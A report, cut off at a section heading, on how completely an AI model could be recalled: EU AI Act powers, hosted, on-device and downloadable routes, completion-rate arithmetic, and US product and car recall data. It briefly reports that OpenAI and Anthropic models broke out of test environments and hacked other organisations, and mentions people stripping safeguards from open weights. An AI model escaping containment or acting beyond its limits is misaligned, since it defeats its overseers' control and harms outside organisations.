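# How much of a widely deployed AI system could be recalled or withdrawn

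## What recalling an AI system means and how completeness is measured

A product recall is an attempt by a manufacturer or a government to get a product back, or to put it out of action, after people have started using it. Carmakers, for example, recall cars with bad brakes. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, has had the power under AI law to seek the recall of an AI model. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could do so "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

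How much a recall would recover depends heavily on where the copies of the model are. A trained AI model is, in practical terms, a file of numbers called model weights, which training adjusts until the model does its work well. Anyone with the file, the right software and a sufficiently powerful computer can run the model. People can copy the file like any other, so only someone who controls every copy can stop the model everywhere.

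### Three routes to the user

Most people use AI as a hosted model, which the provider runs on its own servers or a cloud partner's. Users send requests over the internet and receive answers, but they never have the model's weights. Many apps under other brand names pass their customers' requests to the provider through an API, an interface by which one program calls another. The provider can switch off all of this access by refusing requests.

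In *Deployment corrections*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) note that some partner companies run the model themselves, while others only reach it through the API. They advise developers to record where every instance is running and to bind partners in advance to carry out a shutdown decision. Without such terms, a developer would be relying on its partners' willingness to cooperate.

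An on-device model is stored on the user's own phone, computer or car, usually inside an app or operating system that the maker maintains. The maker can disable the model with an update, but each device keeps a working copy until it connects to the internet and installs the update.

The third route is downloading. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2, publishes the weights, and anyone can download them and run the model without the developer's help. People who have the file can pass it on, compress it, retrain it or merge it with another model, and each derivative is a new file with its own holders. Nobody can shut down all of these copies. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their framework because its restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for them.

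O'Brien and colleagues observe that most AI deployments, especially large ones, run on computers that cloud companies own. A cloud company can shut down a harmful model on its machines whether or not the developer can. This doesn't affect copies on private machines, but it might stop much of the heavy use.

If someone steals or leaks the weights of a hosted model, the provider can still close its own service but has no control over those copies.

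### Recall and withdrawal from supply

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, defines recall and withdrawal separately. Recall (point 16) is any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it, once deployers have it. Withdrawal (point 17) is any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Because people use "withdrawal" for both, this report calls the narrower sense "withdrawal from supply".

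With a hosted model, withdrawal from supply and recall usually happen together. When Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of launch, new users could not start and existing users could not continue. With cars, the two can happen separately. If a carmaker finds a dangerous fault in a driver-assistance model and stops deliveries from the factory, it has withdrawn the model from supply, but every car already on the road still has the fault. The recall begins when the carmaker sends those cars an update or calls them into the workshop. For an open-weight model, withdrawal from supply means that the website offering the file deletes it, which takes minutes. A recall would mean getting everyone who had downloaded the file to erase it.

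The Act defines a recall by its aim, so an effort that gets back one copy in twenty counts as a recall, as does one that gets back nearly all of them. The Act's term "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the definition, read literally, does not cover a system on a hobbyist's laptop. The definition also applies to AI *systems*, whereas the Commission's own power concerns general-purpose *models*, for which the Act does not separately define recall. Courts may well apply the definition to models too, but until they do, it is unclear what recalling a model from home users would legally involve.

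### Who can order a recall

The developer can act on its own initiative if its contracts allow it. In the EU, three articles of the AI Act add duties and powers.

| Article | Who acts | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | The provider | High-risk AI systems that break the Act's rules | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, by type of system |
| 79 | National market surveillance authorities | AI systems that present a risk and break the Act's rules | 2 August 2026 |
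| 93 | The European Commission | General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2026 |

The Act classes AI systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and policing as "high-risk". Under the European Commission's text of *Article 20*, a provider that finds its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. This duty is not yet in force. The copy of *Article 20* on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the two later dates in the table as the dates it takes effect.

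Under the European Commission's text of *Article 79*, a national authority must evaluate an AI system if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds a breach, it must require the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company does not act adequately, the authority must itself restrict, withdraw or recall the system on its national market. The measure stands unless another member state or the Commission objects within three months, or within 30 days if the system falls under one of the Act's bans. Because the high-risk rules have been postponed, authorities can for now use this procedure mainly for breaches of those bans and of the Act's transparency duties. The article sets a deadline for action but no minimum share of copies that the company must recover.

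Only the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can have independent experts test a model, with access through an API or to the source code, according to its summary of *Article 92*. It can then "request" that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to its text of *Article 93*. The request may follow a structured dialogue. If the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, so a provider may avoid a recall this way. When the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also fine providers for breaches of the Act, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

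The first serious candidates for enforcement are OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke out of test environments in 2026 and hacked other organisations. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission had only sent both companies requests for information by 6 December, but formal investigations could open in December or January.

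These cases fit the recall power badly. The legal scholar Gianmarco Gori says in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market, and that its application to models still in testing is unsettled. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can report that it has shut down the offending model and is now using a different one. If the replacement has the same fault, even a complete recall of the first model achieves little.

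The EU's powers also apply only within the EU market. Other governments have to rely on their existing general laws. In the United States, federal guidelines on recall notices might apply if an AI model counts as a consumer product, which O'Brien and colleagues leave open. In 2023, the Italian privacy regulator's order under data-protection law led OpenAI to block ChatGPT in Italy temporarily. In June 2026, US action made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable, which Cornelißen cites as a sign of how fast a model can disappear.

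### Measures short of shutdown

A developer with control over its model has many options besides turning it off. O'Brien and colleagues call the whole range "deployment corrections" and sort them by what the developer restricts:

- **Users.** The developer blocks particular people or groups, or closes the model to everyone except an approved list.
- **Frequency of access.** It caps the number of prompts per hour, the number of users or the number of apps built on the model.
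- **Features.** It filters dangerous outputs, shortens the text that the model can take into account at once, limits how far the model can act on its own, or stops customers from retraining it.
- **Uses.** It forbids high-stakes applications, or cuts the model's access to the web and other tools.
- **Shutdown.** It takes the model off the market, cuts the power to the machines that run it, destroys the model, or bars its return until outsiders have reviewed it.

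The argument for milder options is that a full shutdown harms people who depend on the model. It breaks apps built on the model, which could lead to deaths in some industries. It also sends customers to competitors, who may be less careful. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft pulled Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. They worry that companies will hesitate longer over a model that thousands of businesses rely on. A developer that can throttle or filter a model instead of shutting it down has less reason to wait for certainty before acting.

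Partial measures make it harder to say how complete a withdrawal was. In one of the report's invented scenarios, a company finds that people are using its model to run a campaign to destabilise a small country. It reduces the number of prompts allowed per hour for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services. No one has lost access to the model, so a count of users cut off would be zero, even though the dangerous use may have stopped.

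All of this assumes that the provider still controls the system. EU lawmakers made a similar distinction in the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The recitals envisage abuse-reporting arrangements for providers "retaining effective control" through a platform or web interface. If someone gets round the safeguards, what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the system, including whether it was open source.

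### Completion rate, denominator and "accounted for"

The usual measure of a recall is its completion rate, the share of affected units that people have returned, repaired, destroyed or disabled by a stated date. Calculating it requires knowing how many affected units there were to begin with. Without that total, a government that collects 50,000 illegal guns can't tell whether it has collected nearly all of them or one in a hundred.

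Official reports also use a looser term, "accounted for", which can include units the authorities have written off, traced abroad or stopped looking for, as well as those they recovered. The label is reasonable for closing a file, but it is a poor guide to how many dangerous units are still in use.

An invented example shows how much the figures can differ. A company has sold a million devices containing a faulty model. Two years into the recall, an update has disabled the model on 600,000 of them. Another 150,000 have registered owners who have ignored every notice. Dealers' records show that 120,000 went abroad second-hand, and the company has listed the remaining 130,000, which nobody registered, as untraceable.

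| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate, all devices sold | 600,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | 60% |
| Completion rate, devices with registered owners | 600,000 ÷ 750,000 | 80% |
| Accounted for | 850,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | 85% |

All three figures are correct, and as many as 400,000 devices may still be running the model. The company could also truthfully say that it cleared every shop shelf within a week, a 100% withdrawal from supply. The result also depends on when it is measured, since the same recall would have looked much worse after its first month.

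For AI, the denominator of the completion rate depends on how the system is distributed. The provider of a hosted model can count accounts and running instances, and when it closes the service, the completion rate for users is 100% or close to it, although the weights still exist on its servers. The maker of an on-device model knows how many devices it shipped, and often how many have contacted its update servers recently. A rate based on the second number is higher because that number is smaller, but it leaves out the devices that an update cannot reach.

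A recall of downloaded weights may have no usable denominator for its completion rate. A website's download counter counts the same person twice if they download the file twice, and it misses every copy made from one hard drive to another. Any completion rate for an open-weight model is therefore an estimate based on a guess about how many copies exist.

### Why guns and consumer products serve as comparisons

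Product recalls are the natural comparison for on-device models, where a known maker has to get millions of ordinary owners to do something mildly inconvenient. Recalls of cars, appliances and toys have a much longer history than AI withdrawals, and their completion rates can be calculated because manufacturers generally know how many units they made. Article 79 also treats a risky AI system as a "product presenting a risk" under the EU's general product-safety rules.

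Product recalls are a weaker guide to how people behave when they want to keep what they have. The owner of a toaster that catches fire has a selfish reason to return it. Someone who has downloaded a powerful model may like it, may distrust the government that wants it gone, and may think the danger falls on other people. Gun owners are often in that position. Governments trying to collect guns have also faced the problem that outsiders can't see who has one, and they have tried payment, amnesty and the threat of prison.

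The main difference is that people can copy weights, which neither comparison captures. An owner who hands in a gun no longer has it, but someone who deletes a model in front of a police officer may have another copy on a backup drive. A single surviving copy can supply any number of new users, so the same completion rate means much less for weights than for guns.

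## The arithmetic of incomplete withdrawal

A recall that depends on owners can go wrong at four points. The company has to know that a unit exists, get a message to whoever holds it, and persuade that person to act, and then the action has to work. Each step loses some units, so the completion rate on any one route is a product:

Completion rate = share of units identified × share of holders reached × share of holders who act × share of actions that work

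Suppose a company has shipped a faulty model inside a home device. It can identify 90% of the units and reach the holders of 80% of those. Of the people it reaches, 60% act, and the fix works 95% of the time. The completion rate is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.41. So 59% of the devices still run the faulty model, even though each step succeeds at least 60% of the time.

The formula also shows how much different improvements would raise the rate. Getting 80% of the people reached to act, instead of 60%, would raise it to 0.55. Identifying every unit would raise it only to 0.46, and a fix that never failed would raise it only to 0.43.

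The company has to measure each share among the units that passed the previous step. Suppose a survey finds that 60% of all owners would act, but the company can reach only those who registered their device. The 60% figure is then the wrong one to use, because registered owners may be more careful than the rest. If 75% of registered owners act, the completion rate is 0.51.

### How the formula applies to each route

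The provider of a hosted model can skip most of these steps by closing the whole service. If it wants to cut off only the dangerous users, it has to identify them first. O'Brien and colleagues note that paying customers are easier to identify than people who use the model through someone else's app. With an on-device model, automatic updates remove much of the need to persuade users, so the third share can be close to 1 among devices that connect to the internet.

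All four steps are hard with downloaded weights, starting with the denominator, because the total number of copies is unknown. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, recorded over 3 million downloads a month of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). *The ATOM Report* (2026) puts total downloads of about 1,500 open models at over 3 billion between November 2023 and March 2026.

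*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records to remove duplicate downloads, but no such record covers copies shared elsewhere. Counts of derivatives are also incomplete. *The ATOM Report* relies on a label naming the parent model, and it leaves out re-uploads in the file formats people use to run models on their own machines. Those copies are probably among the hardest to recall.

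Derivatives also reduce the fourth share, because someone can delete the original and keep a retrained version. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces 146 derivatives of one IBM model, Granite 3.1. A recall notice that named only the original file would leave all of them in place.

### Why an average over routes misleads

Most AI systems in wide use reach people by more than one route. Suppose a model has 10 million users, of whom 95% use it on the provider's servers, 4% have it on a device and 1% have downloaded the weights.

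| Route | Users | Recovered | Not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 9,500,000 | 9,500,000 (100%) | 0 |
| On-device | 400,000 | 360,000 (90%) | 40,000 |
| Downloaded weights | 100,000 | 30,000 (30%) | 70,000 |
| All routes | 10,000,000 | 9,890,000 (98.9%) | 110,000 |

A rate of 98.9% would be very good for a car recall, but here 70,000 people still have the weights. The overall rate hardly depends on how many of the 100,000 downloaders comply. It would have been 98.6% if they had all ignored the recall and 99.6% if they had all complied. A regulator that sees only the overall rate can't tell whether the recall of the weights completely failed or succeeded, so it should ask for a separate rate for each route.

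### One surviving copy is enough

When OpenAI found that an April 2025 update had made its hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering, it went back to the previous version. As Casper and colleagues point out, OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Removing that model completely would require every holder to delete it.

If two holders each delete their copy with probability 0.9, and neither affects the other, the chance that both delete is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For *n* independent holders who each delete with probability *c*, the chance that no copy survives is *c* to the power *n*, which shrinks quickly as *n* grows. With 10 holders, a 50% chance of removing every copy requires *c* to be about 93%. With 100,000 holders, it requires about 99.9993%, or less than one refusal on average. No campaign that relies on ordinary people's cooperation is likely to get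 near that.

The remaining copies can then multiply. If 100 remain and the number doubles every month, there are 102,400 after ten months. The table shows how long it would take, at that rate, to return to 100,000 copies after a recall.

| Share of holders who delete | Copies expected to survive | Chance that none survives | Months until there are 100,000 again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70,000 | practically zero | 0.5 |
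| 90% | 10,000 | practically zero | 3.3 |
| 99% | 1,000 | practically zero | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 100 | practically zero | 10 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 13.3 |
| 99.999% | 1 | 37% | 16.6 |

Each tenfold cut in the number of survivors buys the same 3.3 months, although it is presumably much harder to achieve each time.

Monthly doubling is an assumption, and the true rate could be very different. If copies doubled every six months, the 100 remaining copies would take five years to pass 100,000. Copies could also spread much faster, since a single popular upload can supply thousands of people in days, and people have re-uploaded weights that their developers took down. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. The developer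 may never know this has happened, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out.

### When holders do not decide independently

Raising *c* to the power *n* assumes that each holder decides separately. This is false in practice, and the result could be too high or too low.

Many holders keep their copies on rented machines, and a cloud company could delete thousands at once. Suppose one company stores all 100,000 copies and has a 90% chance of obeying an order to erase them. The average copy is as likely to disappear as if 100,000 people each independently had a 90% chance of deleting theirs. But the chance that no copy survives is 90% instead of practically zero. The chance of complete withdrawal therefore depends on the number of separate decisions, which may be far smaller than the number of copies.

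This is the best argument that a complete recall of weights is possible, but it requires nearly all the copies to be in a few hands. If cloud companies reliably erased 99,000 of the 100,000 copies and the other 1,000 were on private computers, a 50% chance of removing every copy would still require each private holder to be 99.93% likely to delete theirs.

Many holders can also refuse for the same reason. If a court suspended the order, or an online community decided that the recall was censorship, thousands of people might keep their copies. An early announcement could create new holders, as people hurried to download the file before it was removed.

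For the same average chance of deletion, complete withdrawal is less likely when some holders are more likely to delete than others. If two people each have a 90% chance of deleting their copy, the chance that both copies are deleted is 81%. If one is certain to delete and the other has an 80% chance, the average is still 90%, but the chance that both copies are deleted falls to 80%. If even one holder is certain to refuse, the chance of complete withdrawal is zero.

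### Which completion rate matters for which harm

Whether 70,000 surviving copies are a disaster or a nuisance depends on what the model does wrong.

Some harms grow with the number of users. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, each person who stops using it means one fewer person at risk. For such harms, the right measure of a recall is its overall completion rate, ideally weighted by how much each person uses the model. A recall that reaches 98.9% of equally active users prevents about 98.9% of the future harm, and the surviving copies of the weights matter no more than any others.

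Other harms occur only when many copies run at the same time. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications rely on a few base models, one flaw can make them all fail together. Suppose a flaw would cause a crisis only if at least 500,000 copies were in use. Recalling 90% of 10 million copies would leave a million, so the crisis could still happen, while recalling 98.9% would leave 110,000 and prevent it. The number in use must also stay below the threshold. In the mixed-route example, if the 70,000 copies of the weights doubled every month, the total would pass 500,000 again in under three months.

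Finally, some harms need only one capable holder, such as someone who uses the model to design a pathogen or break into a power grid. Preventing them depends on every holder with both the skill and the intention losing access, and the overall completion rate is almost useless for estimating the chance of that. If there are 20 such people among the 100,000 and each has a 90% chance of deleting their copy, the chance that all 20 do so is 12%. If each has a 30% chance, it is about 1 in 29 billion.

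Speed matters most for this last group. A late cap on a model's output still slows the production of misinformation. But O'Brien and colleagues note that containment of a pathogen has already failed once a user has circulated its design. Deleting every copy of the model after that would not remove the design from circulation.

Harm can also move from one group to another. If a skilled holder removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, the danger is no longer limited to one copy and grows with the number of users.

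### Who keeps their copy

The calculations so far are mostly based on the assumption that the people who comply are a representative sample of all holders, which may well be wrong. Someone who wants a model in order to commit crimes has more reason to keep it than someone who uses it to summarise emails. Because of this selection, a recall can remove most of the copies while reducing the danger very little.

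Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 holders are malicious. If 80% of the other holders delete the model but only 5% of the malicious ones do, the completion rate is 79%, yet 950 malicious holders still have the model. Some gun buybacks may have had the same problem, collecting mainly low-risk guns.

Similarly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), removing a model from hosting platforms is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can still get a copy if anyone has stored it or uploaded it elsewhere.

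Not everyone who fails to comply is dangerous, though. Many people ignore notices because they are busy or have forgotten that the file is on an old hard drive. Those who still have a copy probably include a few determined people and a great many inattentive ones, but the proportions can't be worked out from a completion rate. Selection is also weaker where compliance takes no effort. An automatic update disables devices whether or not their owners are careful, although a determined owner can keep a device offline.

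### What limits the surviving copies

The argument against this pessimism is that a surviving file does nothing unless someone finds it, wants it and can run it.

Regrowth slows if the main websites keep deleting re-uploads, because most people will not look for the file on obscure ones. Copies also disappear as people replace their computers. If 10% of copies vanished each month and nobody made new ones, 100 surviving copies would shrink to 35 in ten months. The number grows only if people copy the file faster than they lose it, so a takedown that slows copying can turn growth into decline even if it recovers no existing copies.

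Use of a model also declines without a recall. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked researchers' use of 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them. Use rose after release, peaked and then fell. Models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, and those released in 2023 after about 18 months. The period in which use stayed above half its peak was 23% shorter with each later release year. If the general public behaves in the same way, most people will stop using a withdrawn model within a few years, however well the recall works.

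However, scientists presumably switch because something better has come along. A criminal who keeps an old model because newer ones refuse to help has no such reason to switch. A model that can help someone make a weapon also doesn't lose that ability with age, though defences may improve.

Rapid progress weakens the case for ageing in another way. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. If the danger lies in a general ability, such as hacking, a recall may only delay the danger until another downloadable model has the same ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap may be larger for the hardest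 attacks. The Decoder reported that UK and US government testers found Kimi K3, which set a new record for open-weight models, still far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. If the danger comes from a defect in one particular model, the arrival of competitors helps, because users can switch to them.

Computing power is a more serious obstacle. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which limits some of the risk to well-resourced groups. Most of the 70,000 holders in the example might not be able to run a very large model at full size. They could rent machines, but cloud companies might refuse to run a recalled model, and rented capacity may get scarcer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to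 supply it.

This obstacle is shrinking for models of a given ability. Epoch AI found that the price of AI output of equal quality fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. It also estimated in 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on tests. But those models are newer and smaller, and an old, very large file is no easier to run unless someone compresses it or uses it to train a smaller model.

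High running costs therefore do most to limit harms that need many users, and much less to stop a criminal group or government that can afford the machines and needs only one copy.

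## Completion records from product recalls

US recall records show what happens when a company knows how many units it has sold and can ask the owners to act, but can't make them. People may keep using a recalled household product. Federal law doesn't require individual car owners to have a recalled vehicle repaired either, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

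### Household products

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees US recalls of thousands of types of product, from toys to off-road vehicles. For a workshop in July 2017, its staff analysed 865 closed cases and calculated the correction rate, which is the share of distributed units that the company had refunded, replaced or repaired. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*, by the CPSC compliance officer Williams (2018), gives an overall correction rate of 65%.

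That figure includes stock that no customer had bought. Among units already with consumers, the average was only about 6%, according to CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018). Unsold stock is easier to recall because a company can empty its own warehouse and shops can block sales at the till. Suppose a company recalls 100,000 heaters, of which 70,000 are in warehouses and shops and 30,000 are in homes. If it corrects 90% of the stock and 6% of the heaters in homes, the overall rate is about 65%, mostly because of the unsold stock, but 28,200 heaters in homes remain uncorrected.

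Carol Cave, then deputy director of CPSC's compliance office, broke the consumer rate down for the workshop.

| Group of recalls | Completion rate among consumers |
|---|---|
| All products | about 6% |
| Price under $20 | 4% |
| Price $1,000 to $4,999 | 15% |
| Price $10,000 or more | about 32% |
| Personal-care products | about 30% |
| Press release, most buyers unknown | 6% |
| Direct notice to all or nearly all buyers | about 50% |

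The rate rose steadily with price, apart from a dip between $1,000 and $4,999. One recall of 1.6 million units caused the dip, and without that recall the rate in that band would have been about 33%. Owners of expensive products get bigger refunds and are less likely to have thrown the product away. Cave suggested that people may also respond more when they use a product often, but her staff had not been able to test this.

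The gap between direct notice and press releases is the largest in the table. It probably overstates the effect of the letter or email itself, because CPSC allows the direct-notice procedure only if the company can identify its buyers. These companies may sell more expensive products or have closer relations with their customers. One participant described a recall of $8,000 bicycle frames whose maker had a list of all 425 buyers. A toy company that obtained its customers' addresses might still fall far short of 50%.

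Two recalls of personal emergency transmitters, which people use to call for help, had extremely high completion rates. Each involved about 200,000 units, all already with customers. The companies had the customers' contact details, and the customers had an obvious reason to want a device that worked. CPSC put the transmitters in the personal-care group, so these two recalls may account for much of that group's high rate.

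In 98% of the cases the company offered a refund, a repair, a replacement or some combination. Cave said consumers seemed to respond to having a choice. Repairs also had a good completion rate, which she thought might mean people wanted to keep what they had bought. But CPSC counts a repair when the customer asks for it, and doesn't know how many people installed the repair kit they received.

### Children's products

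The non-profit group Kids In Danger filed freedom-of-information requests for companies' progress reports on 96 children's products recalled in 2022. *Recall Reality* (2024), the group's study of the reports it could use, found that companies had corrected an average of 22% of the units that consumers had. The average was 46% when unsold stock was included (the study also gives this figure as 43%).

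Only 34 of the 96 requests produced usable data. Another 31 produced less than nine months of figures, and the data for 23 were redacted under a law that gives manufacturers a say in what CPSC releases. The remaining eight reports were wrong, empty or still outstanding.

Recalls with redactions involved on average 4.7 times as many units as those with usable reports and had the most reported incidents per recall, so the missing recalls were not a random sample. Kids In Danger received 17 months of reports on a recall of 84 toy mirrors but could get nothing on a recall of 2.2 million baby rockers. If the 22% is a simple average over recalls, and the other 62 recalls recovered nothing from consumers, the average for all 96 would be 8%. The true figure could also be above 22%, although it would be odd for companies to hide high recovery rates.

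The 22% and the 6% that CPSC found earlier cover different products and years and come from very different selections of cases, so the difference doesn't mean that recalls have improved.

### Cars

Car recalls have much higher completion rates. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, compares recalls using their fifth quarterly reports, which come about 15 months after repairs become available. By then, owners had brought in 60% of the vehicles that major manufacturers recalled from 2014 to 2018, according to NHTSA's *Report to Congress on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2021).

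NHTSA's update, *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), gives a completion rate of 61% for recalls from 2010 to 2022. The annual rate ranged from 52% in 2015 to 69% in 2022. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives the newest figure, 65.8% for 2012 to 2022. It adds that recalls of child seats, tyres and other equipment usually have lower completion rates because the owners are harder to reach.

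Price alone can't explain why car recalls have such a high completion rate, because the rate for household products costing $10,000 or more is only about half that. Some of the gap exists because NHTSA leaves scrapped vehicles out of its calculation. Car owners also have to register their vehicles with the state, which notes from a CPSC meeting describe as an advantage for NHTSA in recalls.

Completion falls sharply with age.

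| Age of the oldest vehicle in the recall | Recalls from 2014 to 2018 | Recalls from 2018 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 years | 79% | 84% |
| 4 to 9 years | 62% | 63% |
| 10 years or more | 45% | 34% |

The real decline is probably steeper. Manufacturers don't report repairs separately for each model year, so NHTSA classifies each recall by its oldest vehicle, and the bottom row includes some newer cars. NHTSA gives the example of two Toyota Camry recalls in 2013. The completion rate was 88% for the 2013 model and 37% for the 2003 model. (Another edition of the 2025 update, NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), prints the figures for the two older groups the wrong way round.)

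Age matters partly because manufacturers lose track of owners. The dealer has the first buyer's details and sees the car for servicing and warranty work while it is new. Later the car changes hands and the new owner uses a local garage. According to NHTSA, up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles in older recalls have a change of owner or address each year. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with outstanding recalls might not be receiving its notices. The share among all owners would be lower, because people who never got a notice are more likely to have an outstanding recall.

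Some manufacturers also found that, at certain points in their campaigns, completion rates were twice as high for vehicles with an owner's phone number on file. But owners who have given the company a phone number may already be more cooperative.

### What NHTSA's model can predict

NHTSA built a statistical model to estimate how well each recall should do and spot those falling behind. Its staff used data from 3,297 recalls from 2010 to 2022, covering 336 million vehicles. They began with 13 possible predictors, including the faulty part, the size of the recall and whether the description of the risk contained words such as "fire" or "death". They ranked these with random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees.

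The predictors that stood out were the age of the oldest vehicle, the manufacturer, and how long the manufacturer took to offer a repair after reporting the defect. Staff then trained several kinds of model on these three predictors and chose the most accurate.

The model's estimate was within 10 percentage points of the actual rate for 61% of the recalls. NHTSA appears to have tested the model on the same recalls it used to build it, so the model may do worse on new ones. NHTSA has no data on owners' incomes, where they live, how serious they think the fault is or what the repair would normally cost, and any of these could explain the larger errors.

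Delays in making a repair available seem to lower completion rates substantially. The completion rate was about 67% when the repair was available within 60 days and about 45% when it took a year or more. The other edition of the report gives roughly 80% and 50%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. NHTSA suggests that owners get frustrated or lose interest if they ask for a repair and can't get it. However, the huge Takata airbag recalls combined old cars with a shortage of parts, so the cars' age may explain some of the apparent effect of delay.

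Rates also differ between manufacturers. For recalls from 2018 to 2022, Subaru's average was above 80% and BMW's was 49%. NHTSA warns against treating this as a ranking, because companies recalled cars of different ages for different faults.

### Whether danger makes people comply

GAO reviewed ten years of literature, interviewed 27 organisations and found that vehicle owners are more likely to get a recall repair if they think the defect is dangerous. The other four main influences it lists are convenience, awareness of the recall, availability of parts and the vehicle's age.

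The records don't show this clearly. In the CPSC data, completion was lower for products that staff had judged hazardous than for "fast track" cases, in which a company agrees to a quick recall before staff reach a judgement. But it was lower at every level, including among manufacturers and shops, so owners' indifference can't fully explain the gap. Perhaps companies that volunteer for a fast recall are better at carrying one out.

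NHTSA's model doesn't settle the question either. Words like "death" and "crash" did little to improve its predictions, but they are a poor measure of danger. As NHTSA points out, a recall over a misprinted tyre-pressure label might mention a crash, because an overinflated tyre can burst. The model also doesn't include what owners believed. One can conclude only that an official warning of serious danger doesn't guarantee a high completion rate.

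### Why the records mislead in both directions

The recorded rate can be far too low, because it misses people who deal with the danger themselves. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020) gives the example of a toy from a fast-food meal. A parent who hears about the recall may remove the hazard by throwing the toy away instead of returning it for a replacement, but CPSC still counts the toy as uncorrected.

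Suppose a company sold 100,000 toys, and families had thrown out 70,000 of them before the recall. Of the 30,000 still in use, families return 6,000 and throw away 15,000. The official completion rate is 6%, although 70% of the toys in use when the recall began are gone.

CPSC staff accepted in a report to Congress that the rate probably underestimates the success of recall notices. In the 32 recalls they studied, about 25% of the products' likely users had contacted the company. Chuck Samuels, a lawyer at the 2017 workshop, argued that CPSC should use the number of products still in use as its denominator. That would better measure the remaining danger, but someone would have to estimate how long each product lasts and how many people throw it away after a warning, and companies would have an incentive to make generous estimates.

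NHTSA already makes a correction of this kind by subtracting vehicles that manufacturers report as scrapped, stolen, exported or otherwise unavailable from the total recalled. If a company recalls 100,000 cars, repairs 55,000 and reports 10,000 as unavailable, the completion rate is 55,000 ÷ 90,000, or 61%. As with units "accounted for", some of the cars reported as unavailable may still be on the road abroad. NHTSA can't verify manufacturers' reports of either repaired or unavailable vehicles. Its 2026 report mentions an industry finding that as many as half of the vehicles in transit, for example between owners, may be wrongly labelled as unreachable.

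The CPSC figures can also be too high, because they can count repair kits that were never fitted and because all 865 cases were closed. Nancy Cowles of Kids In Danger argued at the workshop that a recall with a poor response is likely to stay open longer, so the sample favours successful recalls. Cave replied that the open cases would eventually close and enter a later analysis, but conceded that they might be the ones with problems.

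Companies also report late or not at all. CPSC normally expects monthly progress reports. For recalls closed between February 2016 and May 2020, GAO found that only 61% of companies had sent more than three-quarters of their reports, while 25% had sent fewer than half. In one case CPSC received nothing from June 2018 to April 2019, then a single report for the whole period. Late figures may arrive after the best chance to fix a failing recall has passed.

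Finally, a completion rate counts every unit equally, however dangerous it is. A company that recovers 80% of its products with sharp edges and 10% of those that catch fire can report a respectable average. CPSC staff also spot-check recalls by visiting shops or calling customers. These checks could compensate for this if they concentrated on the worst hazards, but GAO found no consistent pattern of their doing so. CPSC ran 20 checks on a recall of about 1,800 products with two reported injuries, and 15 on a recall of about 218,000 products in a higher hazard class with 115 reported injuries.

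Counting injuries is also a flawed way to measure whether a recall worked. A representative of the retailer Target told the workshop that her company considers a recall effective if no further incidents occur. Cowles objected that some recalls begin before anyone has been hurt, and that a child can die from a recalled product five or ten years later. In three of the 865 cases, people died after the company announced the recall.

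### Which predictors carry over to AI

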